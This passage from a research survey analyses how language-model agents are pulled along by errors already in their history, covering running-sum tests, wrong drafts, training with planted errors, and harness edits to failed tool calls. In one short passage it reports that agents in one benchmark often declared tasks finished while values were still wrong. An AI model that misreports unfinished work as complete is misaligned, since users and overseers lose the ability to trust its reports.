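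*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an older comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the most accurate model only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. A low correction rate can therefore mean just that a model no longer makes the easy errors. The most accurate model still ended with far fewer errors than GPT-3.5. It started with 94% accuracy, so it made six errors per 100 questions and corrected one, leaving five. GPT-3.5 started with 66% and corrected nine of its 34 errors, leaving 25.

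### Why reasoning helped in the running sum

The reasoning-trained Qwen3 models were the exception on the running-sum task, where their accuracy stayed stable. From this, the first version of the abstract concluded that such models "do not self-condition". A later version says only that reasoning mitigates the effect, although a heading in the paper still describes reasoning as a fix. The weaker wording is more appropriate for a result from one model family on one task.

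Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for this resistance. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, which may make it less likely to simply continue the text. Alternatively, the resistance may come from the set-up, which removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the history and left only the answers. This may lead the model to treat each turn more independently.

Prompting ordinary models to reason did not produce the same benefit. When the researchers told Gemma 3 models to think step by step but removed the reasoning from earlier turns, the models imitated the bare answers in their history and stopped reasoning. When the history contained program-generated reasoning, the models continued to reason but still self-conditioned.

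| Model | Earlier reasoning kept in the history | Earlier reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model told to reason (Gemma 3) | Self-conditioned | Stopped reasoning |
| Reasoning-trained model (Qwen3) | No result | Accuracy stayed stable |

Testing the missing condition would help decide between the explanations. An experimenter could leave the earlier reasoning in Qwen3's history, with flawed reasoning behind each wrong total, and compare this with equally long histories of correct reasoning. If accuracy fell as the share of flawed turns rose, removing the reasoning must have provided at least part of the protection. If accuracy stayed stable, removal could not be necessary for the protection.

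That result would still not prove that the training was responsible, because reasoning about the current turn might be enough. An experimenter could check this by making an ordinary model reason without showing it any earlier reasoning, for example by writing the first few words of each calculation for it. If its accuracy also stayed stable, the effect would not require reinforcement learning.

Sinha and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. This gives some support to the idea that the models handled each turn independently. But a turn counts as correct only if the model adds the new number to its last stated total, so on correct turns the model must have used at least that earlier answer.

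Removing old reasoning can also lower performance. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping it improved reasoning models' scores on a standard test of multi-turn tool use by about 2 to 5%. This is consistent with the removal explanation, because the test had no planted errors and sound reasoning from earlier turns can be useful. But flawed reasoning can do harm. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a conversation in which a model carried a faulty argument through several turns and wrongly concluded that a problem was impossible.

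Agent harnesses treat old reasoning differently. Codex keeps it, so if removing it protected Qwen3, the running-sum result may not apply to an agent in Codex. The result may not apply to other models either. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026), a study of reasoning history in tool-calling sessions, concludes that sensitivity to deleting old reasoning depends on the model.

### Reasoning-trained models that do not resist

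Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and removed the reasoning from the drafts, so both proposed sources of protection were present. A wrong draft still lowered these models' scores by more than 20 points on average. Whatever protected Qwen3 on the running-sum task was not enough when it had to retry a problem.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less, about three and two points respectively on average over the four mathematics competitions. They may be more resistant, or the problems may have been too easy for them. The problems were selected for being difficult for open-weight models, and Gemini 3 Pro solved between 91% and 99% of them without a draft. A model can solve an easy problem again whatever the draft contains, so harder problems would test these two models better.

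Reasoning-trained models also differed in the trading-fund takeovers. GPT-5.1 returned to the assigned goal, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do so consistently after a missed change of goal, even with thinking switched on.

When a model reasons for several thousand tokens in a single turn, its early conclusions become part of the text it continues. A harness that removes reasoning between turns cannot prevent this. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined four models on difficult mathematics problems and found that in 89% of their reasoning errors, the model made an early wrong commitment that its later reasoning did not undo. Later checks often built on the mistake instead of correcting it. The 89% figure covers only failed answers, so it does not show how often models recovered from an early mistake.

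Reasoning models may keep a wrong belief even after finding the right answer. In *TuringSpace*, the study of interactive CAPTCHAs, open-weight reasoning models worked out the correct solution in 58 of the attempts that began with a wrong belief. In 36 of these, they rejected it and kept the wrong belief, usually after describing something that was not on the screen. They could do the necessary reasoning, but they did not use the screenshot to decide between the two conclusions.

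*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) studied long answers with many parts that a program could check. Reasoning models were much more accurate than ordinary ones, but both kinds were less likely to get a part right when more of the earlier parts were wrong. The pattern was weaker for code and stronger for the Kronecker product, an operation that multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another. The errors were the models' own rather than planted, so difficult questions could explain some of the pattern, as difficult tasks could in agent runs. This makes the study weaker evidence of self-conditioning than an experiment with planted errors, but it still gives reason not to assume that reasoning training removes the problem in general.

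### Why the task matters

Much of the disagreement could come from what the models had to do with the wrong text.

| Task | What the history contains | What the model must do | Reasoning-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | Wrong totals from earlier turns | Add a new number to the last total | Qwen3 stayed stable |
| Wrong draft | A failed solution to the same problem | Find a solution that works | Most lost accuracy |
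| Trading fund | Another agent's purchases and reasons | Return to the goal and sell old holdings | Results varied |
| CAPTCHA | The model's own wrong belief | Check the belief against the screen | Most kept the belief |

In the running-sum task, the model can accept a wrong total, add the next number and still be marked correct. In the other tasks, it has to abandon something already in its input. A wrong draft also gives the model an entire method to follow, rather than only a number.

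The running sum also has an exact rule for each step. A model that reasons can look up the word, write down its number and add it, so it has little need to consult its earlier answers. A mathematics problem may have several plausible approaches, and the draft makes one more prominent. Choosing what to sell from a fund is even less constrained. This may be why reasoning protects a model better when the next step is simple to calculate than when the model has to choose a direction.

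A third difference is whether the error is visible. An agent can often see that a command has failed, but it may get no sign that it chose the wrong file to edit. Rahman and colleagues asked six strong models to find the step at which a failed run went wrong. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 21.9% of runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 26.8% and 45.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, both very large open-weight models, found the exact step in less than a fifth of runs. The models were much better at judging whether a whole run had succeeded, so a model that notices a failure may still not know where the run went wrong.

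These differences come from separate experiments with different models, so they suggest an explanation but don't prove it. A direct test would give one reasoning-trained model the same wrong solutions, presented either as attempts at the problem it has to solve or as attempts at other problems. If the explanation is right, the solutions should hurt the model's performance much more in the first case.

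### Training models to recover

If reasoning training alone is not enough, developers can train models on histories that contain mistakes. In part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu trained small models on school mathematics solutions in which some steps were wrong but immediately corrected. These models solved more problems than models trained on flawless solutions. Their training text included examples of recovering from mistakes, which ordinary text often lacks.

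The other method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning. *Pigeonholing* describes how Kumar and colleagues had a model answer twice and rewarded it for improving on its first answer. They also kept the first answer close to what the model would normally write, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by making that answer worse.

*Pigeonholing* tested the simpler change of adding wrong answers to the questions used for reinforcement learning and rewarding the model for answering correctly anyway. The wrong answers appeared either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier replies. Each of three models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, was trained once with these planted errors and once without. In relative terms, the models trained with planted errors scored 43% higher than those trained without them when the test history contained the model's own mistakes, and 60% higher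 when the user made the mistake.

The table gives average scores on multiple-choice tests after three earlier turns with a wrong answer.

| Model | Type of question | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Knowledge and logic | 40.2% | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Social reasoning | 42.6% | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Knowledge and logic | 22.2% | 28.8% | 46.4% |
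| Gemma 2 2B | Social reasoning | 15.4% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Knowledge and logic | 58.8% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | Social reasoning | 45.8% | 47.3% | 65.2% |

All three models improved greatly on social reasoning. The weakest model also gained a lot on knowledge and logic, but Qwen3 4B, the strongest, gained nothing there. Some of the improvement carried over to tests not used in training, so the models had not merely memorised answers.

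Comparison with ordinary training sometimes makes training with planted errors look better than it is. On one set of science questions with a wrong suggestion from the user, Qwen2.5 3B scored 71.6% before either kind of training, 14.4% after ordinary training and 91.5% after training with planted errors. Most of the 77-point gap between the last two scores comes from the damage done by ordinary training, and the gain over the original model was 20 points.

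If the quoted answer is always wrong, a model can also improve by learning to avoid it, which is easier than learning to judge it. That would be a bad habit in a real conversation, where most earlier answers may be right. The gains also did not reliably carry over to live attempts in which a model had to correct its own wrong answers. In those attempts, the model may be unable to solve the problem even if it ignores the bad history.

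Cheng and colleagues tried to teach GPT-OSS-20B to judge a draft before deciding whether to use it. They made 80,000 training examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. Each example began with reasoning that correctly judged the draft. If the draft was right, the example then reused its answer. If the draft was wrong, the example continued with a solution that the model had written without seeing any draft.

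| Competition | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before and after training | Correct draft, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% |

After training, the model did better with wrong drafts on all four competitions, but the gain was large only on AIME 2024, and its scores remained below its original scores without a draft. It also became much worse at using correct drafts, although half the training examples were meant to preserve that skill. On HMMT 2025, it scored lower with a correct draft than it originally had with none.

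The training helps with wrong drafts but hurts with correct ones, so its overall effect depends on how many drafts are correct. On AIME 2024, it helps overall only if fewer than about 51% of drafts are correct. The threshold is about 19% for both HMMT competitions and 7% for AIME 2025. GPT-OSS-20B's own first answers were correct more often than that on every competition, so the training would probably not have helped it refine its own work. The calculation is approximate because other models wrote many of the drafts and correct answers are more common on easier problems.

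Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, which rewarded only the final answer, raised scores by only 1.9 to 5.0 points when the model was given wrong drafts. This is some evidence that training for success is not enough to make a model resist errors in its context, although GPT-OSS-20B had already had reasoning training, so a further round might add little. Still, the larger gains in both papers came from training that included bad histories, as one would expect if models mainly lack practice at recovering from them.

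### Which models the evidence covers

The controlled running-sum tests of self-conditioning used models from late 2024 and 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. The experiments with wrong drafts, repeated wrong answers and inherited runs included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from early 2026. The 2026 experiments on training models to recover from errors used models of at most about 20 billion parameters. These results cannot show how strongly models from the second half of 2026 react to their own errors.

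Two papers from September 2026 include newer models, but they measure only related abilities. Rahman and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on finding errors in finished runs. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested whether models could work out the current state of a system from a long log of operations, without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning set to high, answered 9 of 40 questions correctly from the full log and all 40 from a summary of the final state. In a pilot test on four logs, Claude Sonnet 5 reached its output limit each time before answering.

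GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are not self-conditioning, because the log contained no mistakes by the model. They show that a strong reasoning model can lose track of a long, correct history when the task is harder than a running sum. A test of self-conditioning in these newer models would therefore still need a condition with a correct history, even though the largest models in the running-sum experiment had almost no trouble with correct histories.

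## What happens when past errors are removed or reworded

If an agent's past errors cause new ones, removing them from its history should make it more accurate. Editing the history can therefore test this explanation, and might also reduce errors in practice. The results are often hard to interpret, because removing an error may also shorten the input, remove useful information or leave a history that no longer matches the environment.

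### Keeping only the last few turns

On the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues tried the simplest edit, which was to drop the oldest turn whenever a new one arrived, so that Gemma 3 12B saw only its most recent turns. The smaller this sliding window was, the longer the model kept up the task.

The result is consistent with self-conditioning, but a smaller window also shortens the input, which could also explain it. Horizon length counts only runs without errors, where there are no past errors to remove, so any gain in it must come from the shorter input. The earlier comparison of equally long histories is still better evidence for self-conditioning.

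A window works for the running sum because the model never needs the older turns. But a coding agent at turn 60 may still need an error message from turn 12 or a condition the user set at the start. In Serval's ledger task, models had to recognise codes from as many as 300 steps earlier, which would be impossible with a window of ten turns. A window also can't correct a wrong total, because the latest total stays in the window and the model adds to it.

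### Cleaning up a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce contextual drag by having models clean up a wrong draft before using it. In one method, the model revised the draft. In the other, the model wrote a general strategy without relying on the draft, then used that strategy to filter out the draft's bad steps. The table shows results averaged across six open-weight models. None of the final prompts included an instruction to check the draft.

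| Task | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 59.2% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 57.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 54.8% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| Code reasoning | 69.1% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

Filtering and revision each recovered most of the loss in mathematics and a little over half of it in code reasoning. In science, filtering recovered nearly all of the loss, while revision recovered only about a quarter. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the wrong draft also misled the models while they were revising it. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. On HMMT 2025, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with a filtered draft, compared with 80.4% with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.8% with a filtered draft, compared with 58.6% with no draft.

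These gains are some evidence that the draft's content caused the harm. However, filtering also had the model process the problem a second time, and the new strategy could have helped by itself. Both methods at least doubled the computation, yet on average the results were no better than with no draft. If a harness could detect that a draft was wrong, it could discard it. Cleaning would be more useful when the harness can't detect this, but this comparison included only wrong drafts.

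### Deleting or describing a failed call

Removing a failed tool call can backfire. Gumaan found this by varying what the harness did after a failed call as Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 office tasks by itself. Each task allowed up to six steps, and the model always chose the most likely token. In two conditions, the harness also blocked the model from repeating a failed call exactly.

| After a failed call, the harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
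|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keeps them, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deletes both | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Replaces both with a short description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps them and blocks exact copies | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses the description and blocks exact copies | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting past errors produced the most repeats because it gave the model the same input that had led to the failed call. A model that always picks the most likely token will then write the same call again. If the first of six steps succeeds and the second fails, the model makes the same failed call at steps two through six, so four of its five failed calls (80%) are repeats.

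Random sampling would add some variety, but not much if the model assigns the call a high probability, as Qwen3-8B often did in Chen and colleagues' test.

Yang's advice to clear the history before every retry has the same weakness, because an agent that does the same thing in every fresh attempt gains nothing from retrying.

The description, which named the tool and the kind of error (such as a badly formatted argument) without quoting the call, worked better against repetition. In Gumaan's tests with constructed errors, it removed 76% of the increase in the failed call's log-probability (the negative corrective gain). A bare note that attempt 1 had failed did at least as well, which suggests that the benefit came from removing the call's wording rather than from explaining the error.

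An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the probability of a repeat. In the office tasks, repeats fell slightly, possibly by chance. However, the instruction raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, and it was the only change that helped. Gumaan does not explain this gain.

Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. In one run with blocking, the model kept making the same faulty call but added pieces of the error message to it, so each version was technically new. The model also often described an action instead of calling a tool, which no edit to the history could fix. A stronger model might make better use of the steps saved by not repeating errors, but Gumaan ran these tasks with only this one small model.

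### Clearing the conversation but keeping the files

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested a more thorough reset with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on four real issues from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. Their harness normally ended a run after three invalid tool requests in a row. In the test condition, it discarded the conversation, kept the agent's file edits, and started a new conversation with the original issue and a short summary of which files had changed. Each run could use up to 60 model calls.

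| Outcome of 20 runs | Normal harness | Fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the issue | 1 | 0 |
| Ended after repeated invalid requests | 18 | 0 |
| Ran out of calls | 1 | 20 |

Starting a fresh conversation changed how the runs failed but did not make them succeed, and it raised the average cost by 57%. Jain and Vedam conclude that a contaminated conversation alone did not explain the failures. The old edits were still in the files, so a wrong change could have misled the agent in the new conversation too.

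The study could have detected only a large benefit, because the model had succeeded just once in 40 earlier attempts at these issues. The difference between one success and none could easily be due to chance.

A complete restart, which restores the files as well, helps only if a new attempt has a reasonable chance of success. Jain and Vedam illustrate this with a monitor that restarts runs it expects to fail. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and the monitor restarts 90% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p in the remaining budget, the success rate changes by

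0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05.

The same monitor therefore lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if p is 0 and raises it by 35 points if p is 0.8.

The effect of restarting can differ greatly between models. They used their recorded runs to calculate how success rates on seven issues would have changed if the harness had restarted every unfinished run after 16 calls, with a limit of 30 calls in total. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate would have risen from 82.9% to 85.1%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's would have dropped from 68.6% to 26.3% because it often needed more than 16 calls to finish.

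### When the history and the environment disagree

Pakhomov and colleagues distinguish an agent's record of its actions from the world those actions changed, and examine what happens when an edit means the two no longer match.

Researchers stopped agents partway through a task and saved the history and the exact state of the environment. They could then change either and let another model continue from that point. In the main experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over.

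The first experiment changed the history but not the environment. It used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the slots of a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan, after looking up what belongs in each. In each of the 319 saved states, the environment still contained a wrong value that the agent had entered. The new model had 24 steps to continue from there. Recovery is the share of the next unfinished slots, usually three, that held the right value at the end. A slot with a wrong value counts as unfinished.

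| History that the new model received | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, including the error | 50.1% |
| Error rewritten as a completed correct action | 43.7% |
| Original, plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a truthful note about the error | 65.8% |

The truthful note contained a description of the mistake, the correct value and the fact that the environment still held the wrong one. The rewritten history contained the same correct value, but as if the agent had already entered it. The models did worse with the rewritten history than with the history that still contained the error. If they had simply copied the values they saw, the rewritten history should have helped.

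A model that treats a slot as finished is unlikely to go back to it. This explains only part of the loss, since 4.1 of the 6.4 percentage points came from other slots. Pakhomov and colleagues have not established what caused the rest.

Self-conditioning predicts the opposite result for those other slots, because the rewriting removed an error from the history. But it removed only one error, and the one history whose length is reported ran to about 114,000 tokens. Removing a single error from such a long text may help too little to detect, so the experiment is weak evidence against self-conditioning. It is better evidence that hiding an error can itself cause harm.

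Most of the truthful note's benefit, about 11.6 of its 15.2 points, came from the slot it named. In 47 states where the score did not include that slot, GPT-5.5 improved and Claude Sonnet 5 got worse. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points, while a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect. A harness that does not have the correct value is therefore unlikely to get the full gain.

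The two edits differed in position as well as truthfulness. The note was in a user message, while the rewritten value was in the agent's own action. Chen, Su and colleagues found that models are more likely to reject a false claim when it appears outside their own reasoning, so the note's position may have helped. A false note and a truthful rewrite of the agent's action would separate the effects of position and truthfulness, but Pakhomov and colleagues tested neither.

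Their second experiment varied the environment too. It used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent writes code to carry out requests. They stopped each run just after the agent's first successful change to the apps' data, such as sending an email. They then varied whether the history reported success or failure and, independently, whether the database contained the change. The table shows how often the new model completed the whole task, with 260 runs in each cell.

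| Message in the history | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| The action failed | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success message lowered the success rate by 16.9 points when the change was absent and raised it by 10.4 points when the change was present, a difference of 27.3 points between the two environments. This difference was positive and statistically significant for seven of eight models at the usual 95% level, and for six at the stricter level set in advance. GPT-4o-mini was an exception at both levels, and it repeated the request in more than half its runs regardless of the message.

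A false failure message can make an agent repeat an action that already succeeded. In 40 of the 65 kinds of task, the original action had added a record to the database. With that record present, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact copy in 51% of runs when the history falsely showed failure, compared with 4% when it correctly showed success. GPT-5.5 was less affected, with rates of 19% and 11%.

The messages differed in content as well as in truth. The failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, which may account for some of the effect, while the success message was whatever the app normally returned. The effect also depends on the environment, since a similar test in AgentCE-Bench found a difference of only 3.9 points.

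Pakhomov and colleagues created the mismatch in AppWorld themselves. All 72 successful changes in the original AppWorld runs had taken effect. In AgentCE-Bench, by contrast, agents had often declared a task finished while a value was still wrong.

### Keep the errors or clear them?

Developers give conflicting advice about what to do with failed actions in an agent's history. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, recommends leaving them in, based on experience with the agent Manus. Ji argues, without giving measurements, that a failed action and its error message make the model less likely to try something similar, and that erasing them removes the evidence the model needs to adapt.

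In the same article, Ji warns that models imitate patterns in their history. For example, when Manus reviews a batch of 20 CVs, it often starts repeating similar actions. Ji's remedy is to vary the format and wording of the entries. If a series of similar actions can lead an agent to repeat them, a series of similar failures might too.

Leaving the history unchanged also saves money, because reused computation is cheaper. In 2025, Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million new input tokens but $0.30 per million reused ones. With a history of 100,000 tokens, editing the beginning raises the input cost of the next call from about 3 cents to about 30 cents. Replacing a failed call right after it happens adds almost nothing to the cost, because nearly all of the history comes before it and can still be reused.

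Understanding Data's *Clean Slate Recovery*, a guide for programmers, recommends starting a new session after three or more failed attempts. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a different reason for keeping the history short, which is that performance declines as the context window fills. But *Clean Slate Recovery* also tells users to begin the new session by stating the previous approach, why it failed and what constraints apply, so its advice is closer to Gumaan's description than to deletion. Ji would keep this information too, so the disagreement is about whether to keep the original text.

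The effect of removing a failed call from the history depends partly on whether the call's wording or its information influences the model more. Suppose the odds that the model makes the call are o when the history has no record of it. The wording multiplies these odds by w, which is above 1 if the model copies, and the information multiplies them by i, which is below 1 if the model learns from the result. The odds with the record are o × w × i, so keeping the record reduces repetition if w × i is less than 1.

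In Chen and colleagues' test with Qwen3-8B, keeping the record of the error cut the probability of a repeat from 48.8% to 3.3%, which divides the odds by about 28 and favours keeping the record. In Gumaan's much smaller models, the record raised the failed call's share among four candidate calls from 6% to 54%. That multiplies the odds by about 18 and favours removing the record's wording. Replacing the record with a description of the error should do well in both cases, because a description keeps most of the information and little of the wording.

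Deleting a failed call leaves the odds at o. That is acceptable if the call was an unlikely slip, but not if the model would probably choose it again. An agent would often repeat its own mistakes, since it usually makes a call because the call looks right.

It also matters whether the failed action changed anything in the environment. A call to a misspelled tool name changes nothing, so a history without it still describes the environment correctly. If the agent has edited a file or sent a message, leaving this out of the history can lead it to repeat the work or make new errors because it doesn't know about the change. Combining the two conditions gives the following choices.

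| | Wording has the stronger effect | Information has the stronger effect |
|---|---|---|
| The failure changed nothing | Replace the call with a short description | Keep the record |
| The failure changed the environment | Describe the change without quoting the call, or undo the change and note the failure | Keep the record and add the correction if it is known |

The table combines results from different models and tasks, and no experiment has compared all these choices. Large models probably belong in the right-hand column for ordinary tool calls, but they may belong in the left-hand column when the history contains a whole failed solution. Many of the models Cheng and colleagues tested did worse when given a wrong draft, even one labeled as wrong in the prompt.

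In the opening web-server example, the agent created a config folder and a settings file that the server never reads. If the user clears the conversation but keeps the files, an agent in a new session will find config/server.yaml with a timeout of 60 and may conclude that the job is done. If the harness instead compacts the history to "timeout raised to 60 seconds", the agent gets a false success message like the one in AppWorld. A better edit would delete the folder and leave a note that the server does not read its settings from there.
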